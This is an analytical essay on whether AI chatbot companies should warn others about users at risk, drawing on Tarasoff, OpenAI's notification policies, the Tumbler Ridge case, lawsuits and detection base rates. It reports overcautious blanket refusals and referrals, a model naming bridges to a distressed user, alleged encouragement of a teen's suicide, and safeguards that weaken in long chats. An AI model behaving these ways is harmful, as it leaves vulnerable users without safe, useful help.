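In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university's health service that he meant to kill a young woman. He did not name Tatiana Tarasoff, but the psychologist could easily have worked out who she was. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They did, but found him rational and let him go, and the psychologist's superior ordered no further action. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and about two months later Poddar killed her.

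Tatiana Tarasoff's parents sued, and in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens. The duty applies if the therapist recognises the danger, or should have by the standards of the profession. Depending on the case, reasonable care may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step. Justice Mathew Tobriner wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins." Justice William Clark dissented, arguing that more people would get hurt because patients who feared exposure would avoid treatment or hide their violent thoughts.

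California's legislature later narrowed the duty to cases where a patient has communicated a serious threat of violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. Therapists can meet it by making reasonable efforts to tell the victim and the police. Many other states impose a similar duty. Texas lets therapists tell the police, but its Supreme Court refused in 1999 to make them liable for staying silent. In Canada, the Supreme Court held the same year in *Smith v. Jones* that even a lawyer may disclose a client's secrets, but doesn't have to, when an identifiable person or group faces a clear and imminent risk of death or serious injury.

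These rules concern danger to others. In 1978, a California appeal court refused to extend *Tarasoff* to a psychiatrist who had not told a young woman's parents that she was suicidal. Therapists still owe suicidal patients competent care, which can include admitting them to hospital against their will.

### Do warnings silence people?

Clark's prediction is hard to test because nobody can count what patients leave unsaid. The economist Griffin Edwards tested it indirectly in 2014 by comparing homicide rates in American states that adopted warning laws at different times. He estimated that a mandatory duty to warn raised homicides by 5%. If that is right, either patients kept quiet or therapists avoided dangerous patients, and the duty caused more deaths than it prevented. But people in therapy commit only a small share of homicides, so a 5% rise in the total would require an enormous change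 in their behaviour. Some other difference between the states may explain at least part of the rise.

A randomised experiment from 1997 is more direct, though it measured intentions. Carol Ford and her colleagues had 562 California teenagers listen to a recording of a doctor's appointment. When the doctor promised confidentiality, 46.5% were willing to disclose sensitive information, compared with 39% when the doctor did not mention it. Of the teenagers who heard an unconditional promise, 72% said they would return to such a doctor, compared with 62% of those who heard a promise with exceptions for danger. The exceptions therefore made teenagers less willing to return, but most who heard about them still would have.

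Some people hide suicidal thoughts because they fear being forced into hospital. One respondent told the Imagining the Digital Future Center about confiding in a chatbot instead of a therapist because of this fear. If a chatbot company adopted the therapist's rules, that person would have a reason to tell nobody.

### What OpenAI does about signs of danger

OpenAI has described its procedures in more detail than most developers. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), it said that it trains ChatGPT to refer people who express suicidal intent to a helpline, such as 988 in the United States. The company said it did not report self-harm to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. A small team reviewed threats to others and could ban the account and refer an imminent threat to the police. Other companies also show crisis resources. Anthropic, for example, displays helplines in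 Claude when a classifier detects signs of suicide risk.

The company has since added people whom it may notify, as the table shows.

| What the user's messages suggest | Whom OpenAI may tell | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| An adult may be suicidal | Nobody, unless the adult has named a trusted contact | ChatGPT offers crisis resources |
| An adult with a trusted contact may be suicidal | That contact | Software flags the chat and a reviewer confirms a serious concern |
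| A teenager with a linked account is in acute distress | The parents | Software and reviewers detect possible signs |
| Someone under 18 is suicidal and the parents can't be reached | The authorities | Harm appears imminent |
| Someone may attack others | The police | Reviewers find an imminent and credible risk |

The trusted contact is the most carefully designed of these. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), an adult user can nominate another adult, who has a week to accept. If software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with them. Reviewers then read the chat, aiming to do so within an hour. If they agree the risk is serious, the contact receives a short message encouraging them to check in, without the chat itself. OpenAI's help page, *Trusted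 contacts in ChatGPT*, adds that a chat goes to reviewers for this purpose only after the user has seen the warning.

This arrangement avoids most of the objections to reporting, because the user picks who will learn of the danger, agrees in advance and gets a chance to speak first. But someone who has hidden their despair from everyone may have nobody to nominate, or may not want to nominate anyone. The feature is also unavailable on business and university accounts.

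Teenagers have less choice. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, OpenAI said it would try to contact the parents of a suicidal user under 18, and the authorities if it could not reach the parents and harm was imminent. Parents can keep a child away from danger and take them to a doctor, but sometimes they are the reason the child is in despair. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) limits the notice to what parents need to support the teenager's safety, so parents at least do not see the conversation. OpenAI also estimates users' ages from how they use ChatGPT and treats doubtful cases as under 18, so some adults may fall under rules meant for teenagers.

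Most suicidal users will deal only with the model, so its reply matters more than any of these notifications. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an updated GPT-5 met the company's standards in 91% of more than 1,000 test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77%. The conversations were deliberately difficult, so the remaining 9% doesn't measure how often the model fails in ordinary use. The right answer is also partly a matter of opinion, since clinicians who rated replies agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

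OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might give a hotline number when someone first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer it should have withheld. This weakness most affects the people who confide at greatest length. In 2026 the company tested giving the model short summaries of earlier warning signs. OpenAI reported that safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others.

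### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Eleven days later it emerged that OpenAI had considered alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) about her in June 2025. It had identified her account through its efforts to detect "furtherance of violent activities", according to the Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026).

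OpenAI explained its decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister from its vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026). Software detected the account, and staff reviewed it to decide whether to ban it and whether to tell the police. They banned it but did not refer it to the police, because they "did not identify credible and imminent planning". After the police released the killer's name, OpenAI discovered that she had opened a second account, and gave the police that one too.

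About a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the police, but the company's leaders decided against it, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*. Its publisher, Edelson, is a law firm that has sued OpenAI, and the piece summarises reporting by the Wall Street Journal. British Columbia goes further in the lawsuit it filed in California in September, alleging that the review team recommended a referral and management refused. No court has tested the allegations. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, reports that the company has declined to give the province the conversations, so outsiders cannot judge how alarming they were.

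The province claims that one call to the RCMP could have prevented the attack. It might have, since officers had already visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns, and a report from OpenAI could have added to what they knew. But in Berkeley the psychologist did call the police, who questioned Poddar and released him.

Requiring an imminent threat makes more sense for a therapist than for a company that bans users. A therapist who is worried but unsure can see the patient again next week. After OpenAI banned the account, it could no longer monitor new conversations there, and the user lost any restraining influence the assistant might have had. A company that bans someone for planning violence should therefore decide at that point whether to make a referral, even if an attack seems months away.

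O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun revising its criteria several months earlier, with help from mental health and police experts. Under the new rules, the company can refer a user even if they have not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. OpenAI would now refer the June 2025 account. If those rules were in force before February, a review of accounts banned under the old ones might have identified it. O'Leary also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return and regular reviews of the thresholds at which software flags violence.

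Looser criteria will also send the police to more people who were never going to hurt anyone. OpenAI could help outsiders weigh that harm by publishing how many users it refers and how many of those referrals the police find justified.

Victims and their families have also sued OpenAI. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reports 37 claims. In September OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). It argued that courts in British Columbia should hear the cases, partly because the witnesses and records are there.

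The company has addressed the question of duty more directly in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. *Tarasoff* rested on the special relationship between therapist and patient, and an assistant's users are not patients. But courts can recognise new special relationships, as California's Supreme Court did in 2018 when it held that universities must protect students from foreseeable violence in class. The case for a duty is strongest when employees have read a conversation and recognised a threat, because the company then knows much of what the Berkeley psychologist knew. It is much weaker when the conversation is one of billions that no human has seen.

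### Crisis protocols and the suicide lawsuits

Legislators have so far required less than *Tarasoff* did. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, applies to companion chatbots, meaning those that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. An assistant that remembers its users might qualify. The company must have a protocol to stop the chatbot producing content about suicide or self-harm that could endanger users, and must refer anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. It must publish the protocol and, from July 2027, report each year how many referrals it made. People harmed by a violation can sue.

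SB 243 doesn't require a company to tell parents or the police, although ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns* describes California's legislation as doing so in some cases. New York's law on AI companions similarly requires a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to help. The number of referrals is easy to report but is a poor measure of safety, since a chatbot could show a hotline number every time and still give dangerous advice below it.

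Canada may go further. Bill C-34, which the government introduced in June 2026, would require chatbot companies to act responsibly and have crisis protocols for violence as well as suicide and self-harm, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, the founder of an organisation that campaigns for AI safety in Canada, said the bill's effect would depend on the details. The Department of Justice Canada's legal review, *Bill C-34* (2026), lists protection from unreasonable search among the rights the bill affects.

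Unlike the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, the suicide lawsuits mainly claim that the chatbot itself made things worse. A company can be liable for a harmful product even if it has no duty to report its users. The first prominent case concerned Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida who had formed an attachment to a Character.AI chatbot. A federal judge let most of his mother's claims go ahead in 2025, and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026.

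The best-known case against OpenAI is *Raine v. OpenAI*, which the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine filed in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide and that the company deliberately weakened its safeguards beforehand. They also allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that no one stepped in. OpenAI denies responsibility and has said that ChatGPT urged him more than 100 times to seek help. ChatGPT could have both urged him to seek help and encouraged his suicide, because a model can repeat a hotline number and still discuss what it should refuse to discuss.

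A California court has since combined Raine's case and similar ones into a single proceeding, as OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) confirms. On 1 December 2026 it consisted of 33 lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One of the newest, about a 15-year-old boy, is among three that the campaign group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced in October. That month eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI in separate but coordinated cases, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* makes clear that it is still undecided whether the law can hold the company responsible for the deaths.

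### How often a warning is right

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users have conversations in a given week that include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was about 1.2 million people. OpenAI has not published a newer rate. If the rate stayed the same, the number would have risen to about 1.35 million by February 2026, when ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users.

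Far fewer people die by suicide than show signs of suicide risk in their chats with ChatGPT. Altman guessed in 2025 that as many as 1,500 people a week might talk to ChatGPT about suicide before killing themselves, according to ConsumerAffairs' *ChatGPT says it may start alerting authorities when suicide is mentioned*. He reached the figure by assuming that ChatGPT's users die by suicide at the same rate as everyone else. Even if all 1,500 had written openly about their plans, they would be about one in 800 of the people whose chats contained such signs that week.

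Detecting the 0.15% is also difficult. Imagine a detector with a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of people at risk, and a specificity of 99%, meaning that it correctly leaves alone 99% of everyone else. Both figures are invented for the example. Among a million users, 1,500 are at risk and 998,500 are not:

correct flags = 1,500 × 0.90 = 1,350

wrong flags = 998,500 × 0.01 = 9,985

share of flags that are right = 1,350 / (1,350 + 9,985) ≈ 12%

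The detector wrongly flags only one safe person in a hundred, but there are so many safe people that false alarms outnumber correct flags by seven to one. The people wrongly flagged might include a novelist, a nurse with a question about a patient, or someone grieving for a brother. OpenAI notes in a footnote that its estimate has the same problem, so the 0.15% figure depends on how well the company's own detection works.

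Now suppose the company announces that it will report people at risk, and a third of them stop writing about it.

| Per million users | Everyone speaks freely | A third of those at risk fall silent |
|---|---|---|
| People at risk | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| People at risk who say so | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| Found by the detector | 1,350 | 900 |
| Missed | 150 | 600 |
| Wrongly flagged | 9,985 | 9,985 |
| Share of flags that are right | 12% | 8% |

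The number of people missed is four times as high. Even a perfect detector would not make up for the loss, because it would find only the 1,000 who still write about it. The one-third share who fall silent is an assumption, and the teenagers in Ford's experiment suggest the true share could be smaller. But the 500 who fall silent also lose the supportive reply, which they would have received without any report.

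Human reviewers can remove many of the wrong flags, but with 900 million users, the detector would produce about 10 million flags a week. At five minutes each, reading them would take more than 21,000 full-time staff. A company with a small review team has to set a much stricter threshold for sending chats to reviewers, so it will miss more people.

Violence is rarer still. If ten users in a million were planning an attack, the same detector would find nine of them and wrongly flag about 10,000 others, so fewer than one flag in a thousand would be right.

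### When to reply and when to call the police

A flag that is right 12% of the time is a good reason to be kind to someone and a poor reason to send officers to their home. Acting on a flag is worthwhile if the expected benefit to people at risk exceeds the expected harm to everyone else. That happens when the probability that the flag is right is above this threshold:

threshold = harm of a mistake / (harm of a mistake + benefit when right)

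Suppose that either response does 20 units of good on average when it reaches someone at risk. An unneeded supportive reply might puzzle or annoy the novelist, for 1 unit of harm. An unneeded police visit can frighten people, expose a secret to their family or employer, and in the worst case end in violence, for 60 units. The thresholds are then:

supportive reply: 1 / (1 + 20) ≈ 5%

police call: 60 / (60 + 20) = 75%

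A flag with a 12% chance of being correct is above the threshold for a reply but far below the threshold for calling the police. The units are invented, but the police threshold will remain higher as long as a wrong police visit does much more harm than a wrong reply. The formula also leaves out people who stay silent because their disclosures might be reported, and counting them would raise the police threshold further.

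Between the two, the assistant could do what a detector cannot and ask the drinker directly whether they are thinking of killing themselves. A 2014 review by Tania Dazzi and colleagues found no evidence that this question gives people the idea. Suppose that 80% of the people correctly flagged say yes, as do 5% of those wrongly flagged. Then 1,080 people who are at risk and about 500 who are not say yes, so 68% of those who say yes are at risk. The question takes the novelist a few seconds to answer and reveals nothing to anyone else. But it works only if people can answer truthfully without fear, and if every yes brought the police, they would learn to say no.

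If the drinker writes that they have already hurt themselves, an ambulance might do 30 times as much good as a visit to someone with vaguer thoughts. That would raise the benefit from 20 to 600 units and lower the threshold from 75% to 9%. The assistant should urge them to call emergency services or get someone nearby to do it. A company that can contact emergency services for them has good reason to, even if they are an adult. A general policy of not reporting self-harm protects people's willingness to speak, but it is hard to defend when someone is likely to die within the hour.

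The user's wish for privacy counts for less when the threat is to somebody else, because the person in danger has not chosen to trust the company's discretion and cannot ask for help. The company should still have a trained person read the conversation in context before it calls the police, since few automatic flags for violence are right.

Therapists usually explain the exceptions to confidentiality at the first session, before the patient has said anything that might trigger one. An assistant can do the same when a user first mentions despair, by explaining in a sentence or two who might be told and in what circumstances. This explanation could be fairly reassuring for an adult using ChatGPT, because talking about suicide does not by itself lead OpenAI to call the police.

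## What wrong advice costs

Most people who confide in an assistant are in no immediate danger, and nobody will alert a relative or the police about them. They are more likely to be harmed by ordinary bad advice. What they disclose helps the assistant avoid giving it, so a careless answer is harder to excuse.

An adviser's best information usually comes from the person asking. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's own account matched the one they finally accepted. The same advice can be safe for one person and dangerous for another, so *Safe for Whom?* (2025) defines safety by what could happen when a particular user acts on an answer.

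An assistant that ignores what someone has told it about their drinking when advising them is more at fault than one that never knew. The person may also be more likely to follow the advice, because they will assume it takes their drinking into account.

People act on what assistants tell them. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites research by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. It also cites an experiment in which people rarely adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons. But a wrong answer can come with reasons that sound good. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude and found clear differences in quality, while ten laypeople rated all three about equally well. Both groups were tiny, but most people who ask about withdrawal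 are also laypeople. None of this research compared people who had confided in an AI with people who had not, so the idea that confiding makes people more willing to follow advice is still a guess.

### When to refer the drinker

Suppose that an assistant can either give someone tips for drinking less or tell them to see a doctor before they cut down. Failing to refer someone who would go into dangerous withdrawal costs 100 units. Referring someone who would have been fine costs 2, for the fee, the lost morning and the embarrassment. These costs, and the probabilities below, are invented. By the same formula as for calling the police, the assistant should refer when the probability of dangerous withdrawal is above:

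2 / (2 + 100) ≈ 2%

| What the assistant knows | Probability of dangerous withdrawal | Expected cost of tips only | Expected cost of referring |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person wants to drink less | 0.5% | 0.50 | 1.99 |
| The person drinks heavily every day | 5% | 5.00 | 1.90 |

The disclosure changes the right answer, even though 95% of the people who make it would come to no harm. Someone who considers only the most likely outcome would give both people tips. The second person should get the referral because a missed case is 50 times as bad as a wasted appointment.

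### When one more question is worth asking

The assistant could refer every heavy daily drinker, or first ask each one whether they have ever had a seizure, shakiness or confusion after stopping. Suppose 80% of those at risk and 10% of the others say yes.

| Per 1,000 heavy daily drinkers | At risk | Not at risk | Share at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say yes | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Say no | 10 | 855 | 1.2% |

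Those who say no are now below the 2% threshold, so by these numbers the assistant should refer only those who say yes:

refer everyone: 950 × 2 = 1,900

ask, then refer those who say yes: (95 × 2) + (10 × 100) = 1,190

Asking the question saves 710 units, or 0.71 per person. This makes it worthwhile if the time and discomfort it causes each person amount to less than that. A real assistant should still tell people who say no which symptoms need a doctor, since ten of those people are at risk.

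The saving depends on honest answers. If more than about a third of those at risk deny having had symptoms, the risk among people who say no is still above the 2% threshold, and the assistant should refer everyone whatever they answer. Honesty therefore benefits people who might otherwise make a needless trip to the doctor, as well as those in danger.

Some people may also close the window when they see the question. The expected cost is 5 for each person who leaves without advice, so the question does more harm than good if more than about 19% leave. An assistant avoids much of that loss by warning about sudden withdrawal before it asks anything.

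Asking can also be worthwhile when people have not said how much they drink. Suppose that 90 of 1,000 people who want to drink less are heavy daily drinkers, and that this group includes, on average, 4.5 of the 5 people at risk. Giving all 1,000 people tips leads to an expected loss of 500 units. Asking how much they drink and referring the 90 reduces it to 221, so an assistant that avoids the question in order not to know has chosen the worse policy.

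### What happens when models ask

In a trial led by Oxford researchers and published by Bean and colleagues in 2026, 1,298 members of the public worked through medical scenarios. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all now old models, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. Hua and colleagues report that the models on their own identified the right condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The people with a chatbot did no better than the control group.

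The models evidently had the knowledge, but much of it was lost in the conversation. Participants left out details that mattered, and the models did not ask for them. The participants were acting out scenarios, which may have made them less thorough than someone in real pain, though they also had no shameful facts to hide.

If missing information caused much of the loss, a model that asks for it should do better. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested this by randomly assigning 13,917 participants to describe their real symptoms, through the Fitbit app, to one of five versions of a Google chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer assistants do. Two worked through questions that medical students learn to ask, and two chose their own questions.

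The researchers counted a version as right if its five suggestions included the diagnosis a health professional had given the person. The four versions that asked questions were on average about 28% more accurate than the one that let users lead. Accuracy was 78% with the standard questions and 72% with the model's own, a difference that could be due to chance. One of the four offered provisional diagnoses after every answer and still beat the user-led version, so an assistant need not finish its questions before offering anything useful.

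The experiment's main weakness is that only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis, and some of those diagnoses may have been wrong. All five versions also ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, an old model. The experiment did not test whether better suggestions led to better health.

Newer models still tend to give advice before gathering details. In July 2026 Hua and colleagues gave models approximating ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude four scripts in which a patient opens with a vague message. Nine of the 12 first replies contained home-care advice. In one script the patient writes that they are throwing up and suspects food poisoning, but they have diabetes and have skipped their insulin, which can be fatal. None of the first replies included a question about chronic illness or medicines, but all three models identified the danger once the patient mentioned the missed injection.

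In another script, a 60-year-old man with stomach pain writes that he is going to drink and sleep. The OpenAI model responded as if he meant water and approved of small sips. With the information that he drank alcohol every day, the model would have had less reason to make that mistake.

The models did ask questions when the patient opened with chest pain, so the wording of the first message seems to matter. "How do I cut down on drinking?" sounds more like the food poisoning message than the chest pain one. But Hua and colleagues ran each script only once per model and condition, without human doctors for comparison, so their results do not show how often assistants fail in this way.

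Microsoft has built a diagnostic system whose main task is asking questions. Microsoft AI's October 2026 announcement, *Building Medical Superintelligence*, accompanied a paper about it in *Science*. The system first decides what to ask about the patient's history and then which tests to order, revising its hypotheses as it learns more, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* reports that it correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very difficult cases, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult reference works. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

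*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier account of the method, explains why asking matters so much in this test. Each case starts with two or three sentences. A separate model holds the full file and reveals a finding only if the system asks for it specifically. In the system, one model plays a panel of five doctors, one of whom is assigned to argue against the leading diagnosis. The panel commits to a diagnosis only when it is certain enough.

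The system's success shows that current AI can find missing facts when its designers make it look for them. But the simulated patient never lies, forgets or leaves, so it is easier to question than someone hiding their drinking. The test also charges a flat $300 for a visit, however many questions the system asks in a row, so an embarrassing question adds no cost. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

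### One mistake, many people

If 1,000 doctors each see ten heavy drinkers a year and 5% of the doctors never ask about seizures, 500 patients go unasked. If all 10,000 patients instead consult one model that tends not to ask, nearly all of them may go unasked. Although the model's replies vary with the wording and with chance, the same training shapes them all.

A patient whose doctor forgot to ask about their medical history can get a second opinion, and the next doctor will probably have different habits. A second chatbot offers less protection if it tends to omit the same questions as the first. In the vomiting script, models from three companies all failed to ask about the patient's medical history at the start.

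A shared mistake is easier to correct, however, because a developer can change a model for everyone at once, while retraining 50 forgetful doctors takes months. When Hua and colleagues added a short instruction to ask the most urgent questions first, first replies with premature home-care advice fell from nine to zero. But the instruction did not ensure that the models asked the right questions. Only one of the three then asked about chronic illness or medicines in the vomiting script. In further tests, where a simulated patient revealed only what the models asked about, none of the three models given the instruction discovered the diabetes before the patient mentioned the skipped insulin.

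A single test can reveal a mistake that would reach thousands of people, so a company has less excuse than a doctor for not checking. It should also repeat the test after every update, since the new version may make different mistakes.

### Replies to people in distress

In therapy, the wrong tone can do as much damage as a wrong fact. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) described fictional people to GPT-4o and several Llama models and asked questions from a long-running American survey on stigma, such as whether the model would work closely with the person or have them marry into the family. GPT-4o gave a stigmatising answer about people with alcohol dependence 43% of the time, and the largest Llama model did so 79% of the time. Most of the models showed more stigma towards alcohol dependence than towards depression.

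A model has no family, so its answers to survey questions about someone marrying into its family may reveal little about how it would treat a person who confides in it. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that survey answers may not predict behaviour. Even so, a contemptuous reply would do particular harm to someone who has been too ashamed to tell anyone else.

In their second experiment, the researchers wrote ten messages that suggested suicidal thoughts, delusions, hallucinations, mania or compulsions, and tested how models replied when given a detailed prompt based on guidelines for therapists. The models replied inappropriately at least 20% of the time, while 16 human therapists replied appropriately 93% of the time. Commercial therapy bots replied appropriately only about half the time, though each answered just ten messages. When a user who had just lost a job asked about tall bridges,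 GPT-4o expressed sympathy, recommended a mental health professional and then named some bridges.

These models are obsolete, and newer ones do better on OpenAI's own tests of conversations about suicide. The experiment also left out substance use, so it doesn't show how any model would reply to a drinker.

### Refusing and always referring

How often an assistant recommends a professional depends heavily on which company built it. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) examined 855 mental health answers from each model it tested. The share that advised consulting a professional ranged from 63.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 97.7% for Grok 4.3. Anthropic's share later rose to 84.9% with Claude Opus 5, while Google's fell from 93.3% with Gemini 2.5 Flash to 80.7% with Gemini 3.7 Flash.

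Referring more people to professionals is not necessarily safer. If an assistant tells nearly everyone to see a professional, people learn to skip that advice, and a heavy drinker cannot tell when it is urgent. "See a doctor before you cut down, because stopping suddenly can cause seizures at the amount you drink" is harder to ignore, but the assistant can write it only if it knows how much the person drinks.

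Referral also helps only people who can and will go. Moore and colleagues cite figures showing that only 48% of Americans who need mental health care receive it, often because of cost, stigma or a shortage of services. In the example of 1,000 heavy daily drinkers, 50 are at risk. If the assistant refers all 1,000 and only half see a doctor, 25 of those at risk remain in danger, a loss of 2,500 units. That is more than the 1,900 units lost to all the needless referrals combined. If the assistant also explains why not to stop drinking suddenly and which symptoms need an ambulance, and this protects half of the 25, the explanation prevents a loss of 1,250 units.

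If someone tells an AI adviser about their drinking and it only refuses to help and suggests seeing a doctor, they get no warning about withdrawal. This omission does the most harm when the person has told nobody else, because no friend or partner will notice the shaking or call for help. The person may also conclude that they shouldn't talk about their drinking, which makes them less likely to raise it again with a machine or a doctor.

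An assistant should refuse some tasks, such as calculating a dose of sedatives so that someone can manage severe withdrawal alone. A mistake could kill them, and they need someone to watch them. But the assistant can still answer the rest, including how to reach care the same day and what to tell the staff there. The instruction that Hua and colleagues tested asked for a summary of what to tell staff, and 10 of 12 conversations contained one. Someone who has typed out a secret might find it easier to show a doctor the summary than to say the secret aloud.

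### What Illinois prohibits

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054*, in force since August 2025, forbids any company to provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. In *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), the state regulator, IDFPR, presents the law as a protection for patients. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000, which goes to the regulator, not to the person harmed.

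It is unclear whether the law covers a general assistant that advises a drinker. The law defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioural health, and it counts alcohol counsellors among the professionals who may provide it. Read literally, that definition could include a plan for drinking less. But the law exempts self-help materials and educational resources that are open to the public and do not purport to be therapy. A warning about seizures looks like education, but six weeks of daily coaching on someone's reasons for drinking looks more like treatment, even if the company calls it something else.

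The law is clearer and stricter about professionals. A licensed therapist may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and note-keeping, but may not let it communicate therapeutically with clients or detect their emotions. A clinic therefore could not offer patients a chatbot for support between sessions, even if a therapist reviewed every conversation, though a patient could still use a general assistant that no therapist reviews. The law also exempts peer support by people who have recovered from substance use themselves, so an untrained volunteer may offer the drinker encouragement that a therapist's chatbot may not.

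The usual argument for licensing is that clients cannot judge quality, and the evidence from laypeople in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* supports it. A regulator can also revoke a licence. But a ban protects people only if they would otherwise see a professional or get no harmful advice, and about half of those who need care don't get any. The state could instead require a company to show, before it offers such a service, how often its chatbot misses danger, refuses needlessly or gives harmful advice. This would be harder to enforce than a ban, because the regulator would need staff who could repeat the tests.

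### Who pays for bad advice

A person injured by an assistant's advice could sue the company for negligence. They would have to prove that the company owed them a duty of care, that it fell short of what a reasonable company would have done, and that this caused the injury. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand reasoned that leaving out a precaution is negligent if the precaution costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. For the person who drinks heavily every day, a referral costs 1.90 and leaving it out costs 5.00, so leaving it out would fail Hand's test. Courts seldom calculate so literally, but they do ask what harm the defendant could have foreseen.

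Disclosure makes the harm easier to foresee. A company can argue that it had no reason to expect seizures in someone who asked only for general tips. It cannot easily argue this if the person wrote how much they drank. The conversation log would then be the drinker's best evidence, though it could hurt them in a custody case. If they had denied drinking heavily, many courts would reduce the damages or award none.

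Causation may be harder to prove. The company could reply that the drinker had already decided to stop that night, or would have ignored a referral. It would also dispute which standard applies, since courts have not decided whether to compare an assistant with a careful doctor, a careful software company or a book.

Under product liability, an injured person must show that the product was defective but may not have to prove that the company was careless. American courts have long hesitated to apply it to words. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. The EU's highest court reached a similar result in 2021, after an Austrian newspaper mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish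 on the skin for hours instead of minutes.

A chatbot, like a book, gives advice in words, but it can also ask users questions and give each a different answer. In 2025, the judge in the Character.AI case let product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. A drinker's lawyer would therefore do better to challenge the assistant's tendency to advise before asking questions than a single sentence about stopping drinking. In many states, the lawyer would also have to show that a safer design was practical, and an instruction as short as the one Hua and colleagues used would be useful evidence. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026 but excludes mere information, so European courts will have to make a similar distinction.

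Liability can also encourage the needless refusals that sceptics of a duty fear. American law generally doesn't require strangers to help someone in danger, so a company takes little legal risk if its assistant declines to discuss alcohol, but once it starts to help, it must do so with reasonable care. Legislators could weaken the incentive to refuse by giving some legal protection to companies whose assistants ask about danger, explain it and refer people when necessary, provided that independent tests confirm they do so reliably.

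## When to challenge the user

An assistant's advice to a drinker about alcohol withdrawal can be checked against medical facts, but there is no similar check when the drinker asks whether they were right to stop speaking to their sister. The assistant hears only the drinker's side of the quarrel. A friend might know the sister, remember the last quarrel or hear her version later. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *ELEPHANT*, a study of flattery by language models, that a friend may also consider how the advice will affect everyone involved, while a model is not part of the community that would hold it accountable. If the drinker has told nobody else, the assistant's opinion may be the only one they get.

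A frank account can still be mistaken, because people can sincerely believe a flattering version of events. In an experiment by Gratch and colleagues, thinking that no human was listening reduced impression management (shading a story to look good) but did not change people's scores for self-deception. A drinker who writes that their drinking has never affected anyone may sincerely believe it and still be wrong.

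Some invented numbers show how little a favourable account proves. Imagine that 100 people describe a family quarrel, and that 50 of them were mostly in the right. Of those 50, 45 tell a story in which they were right. So do 35 of the 50 who were mostly in the wrong, five of them to look good and 30 because they believe it. The share of these storytellers who really were in the right is:

45 / (45 + 35) ≈ 56%

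If talking to a machine persuades the five to tell the truth, the share rises only slightly:

45 / (45 + 30) = 60%

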